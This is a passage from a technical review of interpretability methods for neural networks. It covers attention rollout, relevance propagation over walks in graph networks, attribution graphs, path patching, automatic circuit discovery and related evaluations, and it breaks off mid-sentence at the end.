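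Rollout also produces the same map whichever output an analyst wants to explain, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out. If an image classifier gives similar scores to a scratch and a stain, the map cannot show which parts of the image support each answer. In models that generate text, the masking of later words biases both methods towards early tokens unless the analyst corrects for it. Flow also requires computation that grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens. *AtMan* (2023), which presents a competing method, dismisses flow as too computationally demanding for large language models.

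*Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) specifies that "influence" in a rollout describes the rollout calculation, not exactly how the model's internal vectors change. Under this definition, a large rollout score alone is not evidence that the model uses the path.

### Relevant walks in graph networks

A better path score would include the values that pass along the links. *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (Schnake, Eberle and colleagues, 2020) presents such a score for graph networks. It scores walks, which are paths with one node per layer that may stay at the same node for several layers.

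GNN-LRP builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the output score back through the network as credit, one layer at a time. It divides each unit's credit among the units that fed it, in proportion to their contributions, so the total stays roughly the same.

Take three nodes in a row, left, middle and right, with starting values of 3, 1 and 0. In each of two rounds, every node adds its neighbours' values to its own. After the first round the values are 4, 4 and 1. The output is the right node's value after the second round, which is 4 + 1 = 5. Tracing this 5 backwards gives three walks with nonzero credit:

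| Walk | Credit |
|---|---|
| left → middle → right | 3 |
| middle → middle → right | 1 |
| middle → right → right | 1 |

A method that scores only the starting nodes gives the left node 3 and the middle node 2. Removing the middle node would lower the output to 0, a larger drop than its score of 2 suggests, because the left node's contribution also passes through the middle node. The walk scores predict this correctly, since all three walks include the middle node.

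Real nodes hold many units, and some connections are negative. For a standard graph convolutional network, the rule for extending a walk backwards from node *K* to node *J* is

$$R_{jKL\ldots}=\sum_{k\in K}\frac{\lambda_{JK}\,h_j\,w^{\wedge}_{jk}}{\sum_{J}\sum_{j\in J}\lambda_{JK}\,h_j\,w^{\wedge}_{jk}}\;R_{kL\ldots},\qquad w^{\wedge}=w+\gamma\max(0,w)$$

Here *j* and *k* are units within nodes *J* and *K*, $\lambda_{JK}$ is the edge strength, $h_j$ is the activation of unit *j*, and $w_{jk}$ is a learned weight. The analyst chooses γ. Suppose contributions of 3 and −2 produce an output of 1. Their credits are 3 and −2 with γ = 0, and 1.5 and −0.5 with γ = 1. Both pairs add up to 1, so the total does not determine which is right. Schnake and colleagues prefer γ above zero because γ = 0 gives noisy scores in deep networks.

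They tested the scores on seven combinations of network and task, including molecules, images and sentences. They added nodes to an empty graph in the order that should raise the output fastest, and removed nodes from the full graph in the order that should change it least. GNN-LRP did best at removal in all seven cases and at addition in six. On sentences, GNNExplainer, which learns a mask over the edges, was slightly better at addition (20.23, against 20.05 for GNN-LRP and 15.27 for a random order). These tests use the summed scores of all walks within a group of nodes, so they support those sums more directly than the score of any single walk.

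The original algorithm also needs a separate calculation for every walk. A three-layer network with 30 nodes, all linked to each other, has 810,000 walks. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) finds the highest-scoring walks without listing every walk, and its running time no longer grows exponentially with depth. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) uses a related shortcut to add up the scores of the walks within a chosen part of the graph.

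### A transformer as a graph of lookups

In a transformer, credit also has to pass through the softmax and the feed-forward networks. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, treat attention heads and feed-forward networks as the same kind of operation, a lookup:

$$\text{output}=\phi(S)\,U$$

Each component computes scores *S*, turns them into selection weights φ(*S*) and uses these to take a weighted sum of the values *U*. In an attention head, the selection weights are the attention weights. In a feed-forward network, they are the neuron activations, and each neuron has a fixed value vector. Every component adds its output to the residual stream, a running total from which later components take their input. Chen and colleagues hold the selection weights and a normalisation step fixed at their values for a given text, which turns the model into a linear graph.

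The UNPACK algorithm traces the score of the predicted token backwards through this graph. At an attention head, it divides the credit among the source positions according to what each added to the output. It then passes the credit to the earlier components that produced the key, query and value, giving a third to each. UNPACK therefore includes the values, which rollout omits, and gives some credit for attracting attention, though the equal split is a convention rather than a measurement.

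On prompts with a repeated name, dividing the credit by attention weight alone ranked the first position, an attention sink, as the top token 32% of the time. UNPACK's rule, which also takes the values into account, never did this. The algorithm also needs a limit on how far credits can grow when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Without this limit, the token rankings were no better than chance in a test on 15 texts.

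Chen and colleagues checked the graph's link strengths with 156 knockouts in Pythia-6.9B, an open language model. They define the strength of a link from a component to an attention head as the spread of the component's contributions to the head's scores across source positions, since adding the same number to every score would not change the attention weights. For links to feed-forward networks, they use the length of the contribution. They then add up the strengths of each component's links to all later heads or all later feed-forward networks.

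Each knockout subtracted one component's output from the input of the later attention layers or the later feed-forward networks. The researchers then measured how much worse the model predicted new text. Within a layer, the rank correlation between total link strength and this damage averaged 0.86 for attention and 0.90 for feed-forward networks. In four smaller Pythia models, it ranged from 0.72 to 0.96.

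This is good evidence that the strengths rank components by how much later layers rely on them. But a knockout cuts all of a component's links to one kind of layer at once, so it does not test any single link or path. The strengths are also calculated before credit is divided, so the knockouts do not test UNPACK's rules for tracing paths.

To test the paths, Chen and colleagues used a task in which GPT-2 completes "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to" with "Alice". Earlier researchers had used path patching, which overwrites a link with its value from another prompt, to find which heads feed into which others. UNPACK recovered three of these connections. In the correct branch (key, query or value), it found the expected type of head in at least 95% of traces, with a median rank between 1 and 3.

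Those rankings exclude the first layer, whose components received high credit on every prompt. To find out why, the researchers removed the repetition from the prompts by using three different names. In layers 2 to 6, the share of traces containing heads from the known connections fell by 30 to 70 percentage points, while the share for the first layer's heads hardly changed. High credit can therefore reflect a constant contribution unrelated to the task, and the researchers needed matched prompts to detect this.

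### Anthropic's attribution graphs

Heads and feed-forward networks are large units that take part in many unrelated computations. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, Anthropic, 2025) uses smaller nodes called features, which often correspond to a recognisable concept such as a particular word or "in an acronym". The researchers trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward networks that produces similar outputs from a small number of active features. In a test that excluded the easiest prompts, an 18-layer model with this substitute chose the same next token as the original model 50% of the time.

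An attribution graph explains one prompt, so the researchers can correct the substitute for that prompt. They add its remaining errors as extra nodes and hold the attention weights and normalisation fixed, after which every output matches the original. The edge from feature *s* to feature *t* is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature. The weight $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the linear routes between the two features, through attention heads and past them. A feature's incoming edges add up to its input, before the threshold that determines whether it becomes active.

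To score longer paths, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges, rescale each node's incoming edges to add up to 1, and call the result *A*. The total influence over paths of every length is

$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\cdots=(I-A)^{-1}-I$$

As in rollout, the score of a path is the product of its links. With absolute values, two paths with opposite effects both count as influence, even if they cancel out.

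The graph describes the substitute, so the researchers tested it by intervening on the original model. Across pairs of features, the influence score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect that ablating the earlier feature had on the later one. In a separate test, they made the same changes in both models and found that the effects one layer later were similar in direction (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A long path in an attribution graph is therefore less certain than a short one.

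A graph built with fixed attention weights also misses some influence, because it includes changes in the values that heads pass on but not changes in the weights. In one example, the model finishes the acronym NDAG after the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N". The graph contains clear paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" but almost no influence from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" acts mainly by changing where the heads attend. In the earlier example where one input acted only through a query, such a graph would assign that input no influence, although removing it would lower the output from 0.9 to 0.5.

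### Tracing why a head attended

The gap is most obvious when a model copies a word. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original attribution graph has a strong edge from "Sally" to the output. This edge is correct, but it does not explain why the model picked that word from the text.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in this step. An attention score is a product of two vectors, so if each vector is a sum of features, the score splits into one term for every pair:

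$$s=\sum_m\sum_n a_m\,b_n\;u_m^{\top}W_{QK}\,u_n+\ldots$$

Here $a_m$ and $b_n$ are the activations of features at the query and key positions, $u_m$ and $u_n$ are their vectors, and $W_{QK}$ combines the query and key matrices. The remaining terms involve a constant and the part of the vectors that the features do not capture. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge, so they can examine the scores of the heads that matter.

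In the "Sally" example, the relevant heads responded partly to names in general and partly to names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys of a set of these heads, the model stopped copying "Sally" and predicted other typical names for an aunt. They had to change roughly 3% to 10% of all heads, apparently because later heads took over when earlier ones stopped attending. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many changes.

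Another example shows that the graphs for two prompts can have nearly the same edges even though the computation differs. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, strong edges lead from "banana" to the features behind the answer, but different heads carry them. One set of heads responds when the colour fits the object and another when it does not. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

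The method explains attention scores but not attention weights, which also depend on the scores of all competing positions. The researchers still have to look for the important ones by hand. They also place features after every layer to keep the number of routes manageable, so the steps through feed-forward networks are no longer linear. An edge may then hold only for the prompt it was computed on.

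Researchers are still working on the problem. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits attention scores into contributions from pairs of parameter components instead of features. *DifFRACT* (2026), which builds attribution graphs for an image generator, still treats attention as constant and leaves its causes to future work. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) retrains the model to use fewer attention links. In ten attribution graphs, the sparse model needed about one sixteenth as many query–key pairs as ordinary GPT-2 to account for 90% of the attribution. The simpler graph describes the retrained model, which may work differently from the original.

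### Direct and mediated dependence in input scores

Many explanations give each input a single score and leave out the internal paths. In the chain from the first section, where *A* drives *B* and *B* drives *C*, a well-trained model given *A* and *B* forecasts *C* as *B* and does not use *A*. Suppose an analyst scores *A* by the absolute change in the average forecast once *A* is known. Because *B* is *A* plus noise, the average forecast for a given *A* is *A*, and the score is about 0.80.

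A second model forecasts *B* − 2*A*. Its average forecast for a given *A* is −*A*, so its score is also 0.80, even though the first model ignores *A* and the second relies on it heavily. The score includes the dependence of *B* on *A*, which exists in the data and is not a path inside either model. If the analyst holds *B* fixed and raises *A* by 1, the first model's forecast stays the same and the second's falls by 2.

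SHAP, a popular attribution method, can also mix up the two kinds of dependence. It adds the inputs in every possible order and averages each input's effect on the output, so it needs a rule for filling in the inputs it has not yet added. In the first model, *A* gets no credit if the analyst fills in *B* at random, independently of *A*. If the analyst instead draws values of *B* that are typical for the known *A*, then *A* gets a score of *A*/2 and *B* gets *B* − *A*/2. When both inputs are 1, each gets half the credit, although the model uses only *B*.

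### DAG-faithfulness

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) turns this distinction into a criterion called DAG-faithfulness. A directed acyclic graph (DAG) has arrows but no loops. In the paper's graph of a forecasting model, an arrow links an input to a forecast if the forecast still depends on that input once all other inputs and forecasts are known. An explanation is DAG-faithful if its graph implies the same conditional independences as the model's graph.

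The paper derives two conditions. An input should get a score of zero if the forecast does not depend on it given the other inputs. Two models that agree on all inputs that occur in the data should get the same scores, even if they differ on inputs that do not occur.

To test existing methods, the paper uses three models with an earlier value *A* and a later value *B*:

$$f_1=\beta B,\qquad f_2=\beta B+\gamma A,\qquad f_3=\beta B+\gamma(B-\delta A)$$

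For the first two models, *B* is δ*A* plus noise. For the third, *B* is exactly δ*A*, so the extra term is always zero and $f_3$ agrees with $f_1$ on the data. According to the criterion, *A* should get a positive score only for $f_2$. The table shows scores for some of the 11 methods.

| Method | $f_1$ (should be 0) | $f_2$ (should be positive) | $f_3$ (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
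| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

FIT and WinIT replace a removed value with a realistic one from a learned model of the data, and Dynamask replaces it with a blurred version of the series. The paper describes these three methods as the most promising, but FIT and WinIT missed the one real link and did only as well as a method that always returns zero. Only Dynamask got all three models right, by a margin of 0.01. If the threshold for drawing an arrow were 0.02, Dynamask would also miss the link, while TS-MULE would be right about $f_1$.

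The results also contradict part of the paper's theory. The paper argues that SHAP fails on the chain with either way of filling in missing inputs, but KernelSHAP gave *A* a score of 0.00 for $f_1$. The argument holds only when the analyst fills in *B* with values typical for the known *A*.

The verdict on $f_3$ is even more doubtful. With β, γ and δ all equal to 1, this model computes 2*B* − *A*. When *A* equals *B*, its forecast matches that of $f_1$. But if *B* is 1 and a faulty sensor reports *A* as 0, the forecast is 2 instead of 1. The model does use *A*, so the nonzero score from integrated gradients is faithful in the ordinary sense. The criterion counts that score as an error because this combination of inputs never occurs in the data.

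Taken literally, the definition also removes arrows that are meant to stay. When *B* is exactly δ*A*, knowing either input makes the other redundant, so the definition gives neither an arrow to the forecast, even though together they determine it completely. Holding the other forecasts fixed causes a similar problem. If a model forecasts *B* for one day and *B*/2 for the next, each forecast determines the other, so both lose their arrow from *B*.

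The experiments cover only linear models with two inputs, and according to the paper, the main open problem is building a method that meets both conditions. Such a method would still describe only the model, so the causal graphs that some researchers read from forecasting transformers need to be compared separately with known links.

For real data, the paper suggests changing an input that has no arrow from it in the explanation, while holding the other inputs fixed, to check that the forecast stays the same. The third model fails this check because changing *A* alone changes its forecast, even though the criterion allows no arrow from *A*.

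## Testing a path by cutting it

The scores in the previous section rank paths without interrupting them. Chen and colleagues' knockouts came closer to a test, but each one removed all of a component's links to one kind of layer. Path patching cuts a single link, or a chosen set of links, and leaves the rest in place. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced it to explain how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The model has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Researchers call this task indirect object identification, and Chen and colleagues used its known connections to check UNPACK.

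### Path patching step by step

The method needs two inputs. In the original sentence one name occurs twice, so the other name is the right answer. The replacement sentence has the same structure but three unrelated names, so it contains no information about which name is right. To test the path from head *h* to a later part of the model, *R*, a researcher takes four steps:

1. Run the model on both sentences and save the output of every head.
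2. Run the original sentence again with *h*'s output from the replacement sentence. Hold all other heads at their original outputs and record what now arrives at *R*.
3. Run the original sentence once more, give *R* the recorded input, and let everything after *R* recompute.
4. Compare the final output with that of the ordinary run.

Suppose a head *h* has the value 1 on the original sentence and 0 on the replacement, a second head *g* copies *h*, and the output is 2*h* + 3*g*. The ordinary output is 5, and replacing *h* everywhere lowers it to 0. Patching only the path from *h* to the output gives 3, so the direct path accounts for 2 of the 5 points. Patching only the path from *h* to *g* gives 2, so the path through *g* accounts for the other 3. In Wang and colleagues' version, a "direct" path avoids other attention heads but can pass through feed-forward networks, which still recompute.

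The output measure was the logit difference, which is GPT-2 small's raw score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

### What to put in place of the signal

Zero ablation is the simplest way to cut a path, but it can mislead when zero lies outside a head's normal range. Suppose a head's output always lies between 9 and 11, and a later unit subtracts 10 from it. The result is normally between −1 and 1, but zeroing the head makes it −10. The resulting damage is then a poor measure of the information the head carried. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing produced noisy results. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) add in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* that random noise in the input can also take a model well outside its usual range.

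They prefer mean ablation or a value taken from one different input. Both remove the information that varies across the chosen inputs and keep whatever is constant, so the choice of inputs determines what the test removes. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names, because averaging over their original sentences would have kept the information that a name occurs twice, which is true of all of them. They averaged separately for each sentence template, since the same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another.

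### The indirect-object circuit

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and links that is meant to account for one behaviour. Wang and colleagues built theirs backwards from the output, starting by patching the direct path from each head to the output. Patching three heads in layers 9 and 10 this way sharply lowered the logit difference. These "name movers" gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.59. To check that the heads copy names, the team calculated what each would write if it attended to only one name. That name was among the top five predictions in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. Two other heads had the opposite effect because they lower the logits of the names they attend to.

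The researchers then patched the paths into the name movers' queries and found four heads that mattered, in layers 7 and 8. Cutting the paths from these heads moved the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John". *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes the main part of their signal as steering later heads away from the first or second name position, whichever holds the repeated name. The researchers patched again and found heads that detect the repetition of "John". The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Because one of its central links works by changing where later heads attend, a graph that holds the attention weights fixed would leave that link out.

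Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to design inputs that would make the model fail. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name, repeating the right name as well should cause mistakes. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the share of cases in which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. With "John" in the inserted sentence, the share was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone does not explain the errors. They conceded that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

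### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had started to copy the name. The researchers selected eight of them as backup heads and suggested that the model had learned to compensate because of dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network.

A small drop in performance after an ablation is therefore weak evidence that the model wasn't using a path. The name movers had a large effect under path patching because the method held all other heads at their original outputs, so no backup heads could compensate. Path patching measured what the name movers contribute in an ordinary run, while the knockout measured how well the model performs without them.

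If two components perform the same function, removing either one has little effect, but removing both has a large effect. Kadem and Zheng conclude that importance is not a property of a single component.

### Faithfulness and completeness of a circuit

Researchers usually test a whole circuit by keeping its parts and replacing everything else in the model. The circuit is faithful if it then performs like the full model. Wang and colleagues' circuit fell 0.46 short of the full model's logit difference of 3.56, so it retained 87% of the performance.

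Faithfulness alone does not show that the circuit contains everything the model uses. Suppose a model has two identical routes and needs only one. Either route by itself is perfectly faithful, yet it leaves out half of the mechanism. A completeness test looks for the missing half by removing the circuit and keeping the rest. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, put both measures on one scale:

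$$\text{Faithfulness}(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},\qquad \text{Completeness}(C)=\frac{m(M\setminus C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here *m* is the average performance, *M* the full model, *C* the circuit, *M* \ *C* the model with the circuit replaced, and ∅ the model with every tested component replaced. The ideal values are 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness. In the two-route example, a circuit that contains one route scores 1 on both measures.

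Wang and colleagues used a stricter version of completeness, which requires that removing any subset of the circuit leave the circuit and the full model with similar performance. They could not test every subset. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads revealed no large gaps in performance, but a search for bad cases found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. A smaller circuit without the backup and opposing heads came closer to the full model's performance, with a gap of 0.1 instead of 0.46, but removing random sets or classes of heads quickly showed that it was incomplete. Because errors can cancel, a circuit that matches the full model's performance more closely is not necessarily a better explanation.

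The scores also depend on how researchers make the cut. Miller and colleagues list six choices: the size of the units, whether to replace components or the links between them, the replacement value, the token positions, whether to destroy a good signal or restore it in a bad run, and whether to change the circuit or everything outside it. The choice of performance measure also affects the scores. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same combination of choices.

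In the indirect-object study, for example, Wang and colleagues described a circuit of specific links but tested it by replacing whole heads. That test leaves every link between two retained heads in place, including links that are not part of the circuit. Restoring good signals in a bad run is also more lenient than it looks, because they can spread through links outside the circuit. Miller and colleagues found that scores for this and other published circuits were highly sensitive to such details. They concluded that the task a circuit has to perform depends on the ablation, so a figure such as 87% needs its method stated beside it. (A later section takes up how circuits vary between samples.)

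### Searching for edges automatically

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a lot of work. In 2023 Arthur Conmy and colleagues published ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which automates the cutting by testing edges, the links from one component's output to a later component's input, one at a time. ACDC starts at the model's output and works backwards. It replaces the signal on each edge with the signal from a different input, and deletes the edge if the model's output changes by less than a chosen threshold. Testing every edge separately is slow in a large model.

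Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all the cuts from gradients. Let $m_e$ be the message along edge *e*, *u* the total input of the component that receives it, and *L* the performance measure. The estimated change from cutting the edge is

$$\delta_e\approx\left(m_e^{\text{replaced}}-m_e^{\text{original}}\right)\cdot\nabla_u L\left(u^{\text{original}}\right)$$

This first-order formula assumes that *L* changes linearly. It fails where *L* has levelled off, because the gradient there is zero even if a large change would affect *L*. EAP-IG (IG stands for integrated gradients) reduces the problem by averaging the gradient at several points between the replacement and the original.

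Both methods still give one number per edge. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, argue that such numbers cannot represent how the effect of one cut depends on another. They define the interaction between two edges as

$$I_{12}=\delta_{12}-(\delta_1+\delta_2)$$

where $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the measured changes after cutting each edge alone, and $\delta_{12}$ is the change after cutting both. This is the four-run test for two inputs, applied to edges.

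Three small models show what the single scores leave out. In each model, two edges carry the messages *a* and *b*, which are both 1 in the original run and both 0 in the replacement.

| Output | Cut one edge | Cut both | Interaction | EAP, per edge | EAP-IG, per edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, *a* + *b*): either is enough | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| (*a* + *b*)/2: each adds half | −0.5 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
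| *ab*: both are necessary | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −0.5 |

EAP misses both edges in the first model, since either one alone keeps the output at its maximum. EAP-IG finds them, but it assigns the same scores in all three models, so an analyst cannot use the scores to tell a pair of backups from a pair that must work together. In the first model, ACDC deletes whichever edge it tests first, because the output doesn't change, and then keeps the other, so the result is faithful but incomplete.

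For small changes to two messages that enter the same component, Tan and colleagues derive

$$I_{12}\approx\Delta m_1^{\top}\,Q\,\Delta m_2$$

where $\Delta m_1$ and $\Delta m_2$ are the changes in the two messages and *Q* is the table of second derivatives of *L* with respect to the component's input. EAP contains no such term. EAP-IG can pick up some of the curvature but divides it among single edges. The approximation has limits of its own. In the first model above, the second derivatives are zero at the original input although the interaction is −1, so large changes still require the actual cuts.

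### How well the searches recover a known circuit

Because nobody knows the true circuit of an ordinary language model, Tan and colleagues compared the methods on 16 small transformers trained to run known programs through known circuits. Average precision measures how well a method ranks the true edges above the others. The behaviour gap is an average distance from perfect faithfulness across circuits of different sizes, and lower is better. The last two columns give medians when each method is limited to a circuit no larger than the true one.

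| Method | Average precision | Behaviour gap | Share of chosen edges that are true | Share of true edges found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.581 | 0.043 | 0.708 | 0.562 |
| EAP | 0.487 | 0.168 | 0.600 | 0.586 |
| EAP-IG | 0.615 | 0.054 | 0.583 | 0.583 |

In circuits the same size as the true one, each method typically missed more than 40% of the true edges. ACDC preserved behaviour best, whereas EAP-IG ranked the true edges best, so a circuit can reproduce the model's output and still differ from the one the model was trained to use. EAP-IG had the highest median AUROC when Tan and colleagues evaluated circuits at ten fixed sizes, but ACDC had the highest when they used every available threshold.

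Tan and colleagues' own method trains a graph network on known circuits, so that an edge's score can depend on the edges around it. Removing the connections between edges lowered the method's median AUROC from 0.946 to 0.926. When it selected as many edges as the true circuit has, the share that were correct fell much further, from 0.534 to 0.381. This fits the argument about joint effects, though Tan and colleagues caution that interactions need not be the only reason the connections help. The method didn't beat EAP-IG on median AUROC, and it needs known circuits to learn from.

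### Edges between neurons

The edges so far have joined whole heads and feed-forward networks. Arora and colleagues traced edges between single neurons in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B as it chose a verb to agree with its subject, such as "are" rather than "is" after "The parents". They compared integrated gradients with RelP, which replaces each nonlinear step with a linear one that gives the same output on the current text, partly by fixing the attention weights. RelP scores an edge by multiplying the source neuron's activation by the gradient of the target neuron in this linear version. It needs one backward pass, while their version of integrated gradients used ten.

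To keep the number of edges manageable, the search started with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which allow up to 500,000 edges per example. RelP reached over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 edges and offered a better trade-off between circuit size, faithfulness and completeness than integrated gradients. Its best version blocked gradients from passing through other feed-forward layers, so each edge measured only direct influence between two neurons. A version that included mediated influence did worse, probably in part because it credits an edge with influence that travels along other edges.

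The final scores come from the original model, so they do not depend on the linear version's accuracy. But the test's formula replaces whole neurons, and a neuron leaves the circuit only when it loses all its incoming or all its outgoing edges. If the researchers applied it in that form, the test is stronger evidence for the set of neurons than for any single edge between them. A person also could not follow 100,000 edges as a path.

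### A route of four edges

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested a route small enough to examine edge by edge. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model from Alibaba, to follow a series of moves among eight states and write the state after each move. Part of the state depends only on which moves occurred. The rest is a hidden bit that also depends on the order of the moves.

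The researchers flipped the model's internal representation of the current hidden bit at layer 12 and left the written text unchanged. They then checked whether the model's next bit followed from the edited state or the original one. Their score is the share of cases where it followed from the edited state minus the share where it followed from the original, counting only cases where the two states imply different next bits.

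The experiment used two sets of rules for the moves. Under one, a single attention edge in layer 22 accounted for nearly all of the effect. Cutting it lowered the score from 0.595 to 0.035, while cutting a similar edge from the visible part of the state left the score at 0.59. Under the other rules, the same edge was again the strongest of 38 candidates, but cutting it lowered the score by only 24%.

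For this second case, Shih and colleagues chose a route of four attention edges that lead to the position where the model predicts the next bit. Three carry the current hidden bit, in layers 22, 23 and 25, and one carries the next move, in layer 19. They used two sets of test items to help choose the edges, then kept the edges fixed for eight further sets. In those eight, cutting the route lowered the average score from about 0.78 to 0.25, a loss of 0.532 points, or 68% of the effect. If the model always predicts one of the two bit values, the share of predictions that follow the edited state fell from about 89% to 62%. The researchers call the route partial because they had set 70% in advance as the threshold for a strong result.

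The next table shows why the four edges need a joint test.

| Edge | Score removed when cut alone | Further loss when the other three are already cut |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, hidden bit | 0.212 | 0.346 |
| Layer 19, next move | 0.113 | 0.021 |
| Layer 25, hidden bit | 0.078 | 0.039 |
| Layer 23, hidden bit | 0.069 | 0.258 |

The effects of cutting each edge alone add up to 0.472, only 0.060 less than the effect of cutting the whole route. This difference is small because two larger ones partly cancel. Cutting the edges in layers 22, 19 and 25 together removes 0.274, which is 0.129 less than the sum of their separate effects. Cutting the edge in layer 23 as well removes another 0.258, which is 0.189 more than cutting it alone.

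Layer 23 has the smallest effect when edges are cut one at a time, but the second-largest once the other edges are gone. It behaves like a backup for the hidden bit. The edge for the next move shows the reverse pattern, plausibly because knowing the move is of little use when the state no longer arrives. Neither pattern is visible in single-edge scores, however accurate they are.

To test whether any four edges would have as large an effect, Shih and colleagues cut 1,000 random sets of four, drawn from 32 attention edges. The median set removed 0.055 and the 95th percentile was 0.254. The chosen route ranked at the 99.6th percentile, or the 99.0th among random sets with the same make-up of three edges for the hidden bit and one for the move. Its effect is unusually large, but not the largest. One random set removed 1.022, more than the entire score, so the model then mostly followed the original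 state. There are 35,960 ways to choose four edges from 32, and the sample suggests that dozens of them would have a larger effect than the route. Random sets are also a fairly easy comparison, because the researchers had selected the route's edges for their effects.

Other checks make general damage an unlikely explanation. Cutting matched sets of edges left the score close to normal, and restoring the signals on the route brought the effect back. Cutting the route without editing the state also left the model's predictions intact, with about 88% correct. But if these edges were the only way to read the hidden bit, cutting them should have spoiled those predictions too, so the model may have another source for the original bit, perhaps in the layers before the edit. The experiment shows that the route carries most of the effect of an edited state, but not that the model needs the route in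 normal operation.

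## How well learned edges match known graphs

Cutting a path shows what a trained model uses. To find out whether the model's links also exist in the data, researchers need a graph whose true links they know, so they can check whether true links get higher scores than false ones. A common measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true link scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

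Attention weights have scored close to 0.5 in some of these tests and above 0.9 in others. The score depends largely on what the model was trained to predict, which layers and heads the researchers examined, and how much of the graph they supplied themselves.

### Accurate predictions with a chance-level map

The near-chance result of Dubbeldam and colleagues comes from six simulated data sets with ten variables each. In three, the variables follow a joint normal distribution, so all relations are linear. In the other three, each variable is a nonlinear function of its parents plus noise. The researchers trained FT-Transformer, a transformer for tables, and three networks that explicitly model a graph of the variables (T2G-Former, INCE and FiGNN). Each network had to predict one variable from the other nine.

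To turn attention into a graph, they ignored each variable's weight on itself, rescaled each row of attention weights so that its largest weight was 1, and averaged over test rows, layers and heads. For comparison, they used BDgraph, a Bayesian method that estimates the graph of the whole joint distribution. The table gives the AUROC after training on 4,000 rows.

| Method | Linear data, average of three graphs | Nonlinear, first graph | Nonlinear, second graph | Nonlinear, third graph |
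|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-Transformer | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| T2G-Former | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| INCE | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| FiGNN | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| BDgraph | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

Scores varied widely between graphs, which the averages don't show. FT-Transformer did better than BDgraph on the first nonlinear graph and clearly worse than guessing on the second. Ten variables form only 45 pairs, so scores unrelated to the links can easily land 0.1 above or below 0.5. With only six graphs, one good result is weak evidence that attention recovers some kinds of structure. BDgraph also does well on a narrower range of data than its average suggests, because it assumes linear relations and its lead shrinks on nonlinear data.

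The networks stayed near 0.5 even when given more data, up to 100,000 rows. However, Dubbeldam and colleagues ran this test on only two of the six data sets and did not tune the networks' settings.

The networks nevertheless predicted well. On the first linear data set, FT-Transformer explained 79.8% of the variance in the target and BDgraph explained 79.9%, although their AUROCs for recovering the true edges were 0.49 and 1.00, respectively. Accurate predictions are therefore no evidence that a model has learned the correct graph.

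### What the training task rewards

The failure is partly due to the training task. In a chain where *A* drives *B* and *B* drives *C*, the link between *A* and *B* is real, but a network trained only to predict *C* does not need it. Of the 45 pairs in each of these graphs, 36 do not involve the target. BDgraph models all ten variables together, so every link is relevant to its task.

This can explain a low score, but not one as low as 0.5. Suppose a map ranked the target's true links above all other pairs and its false links below them, and was random for the remaining pairs. If the target has a fifth of the true links and a fifth of the false ones, the AUROC is

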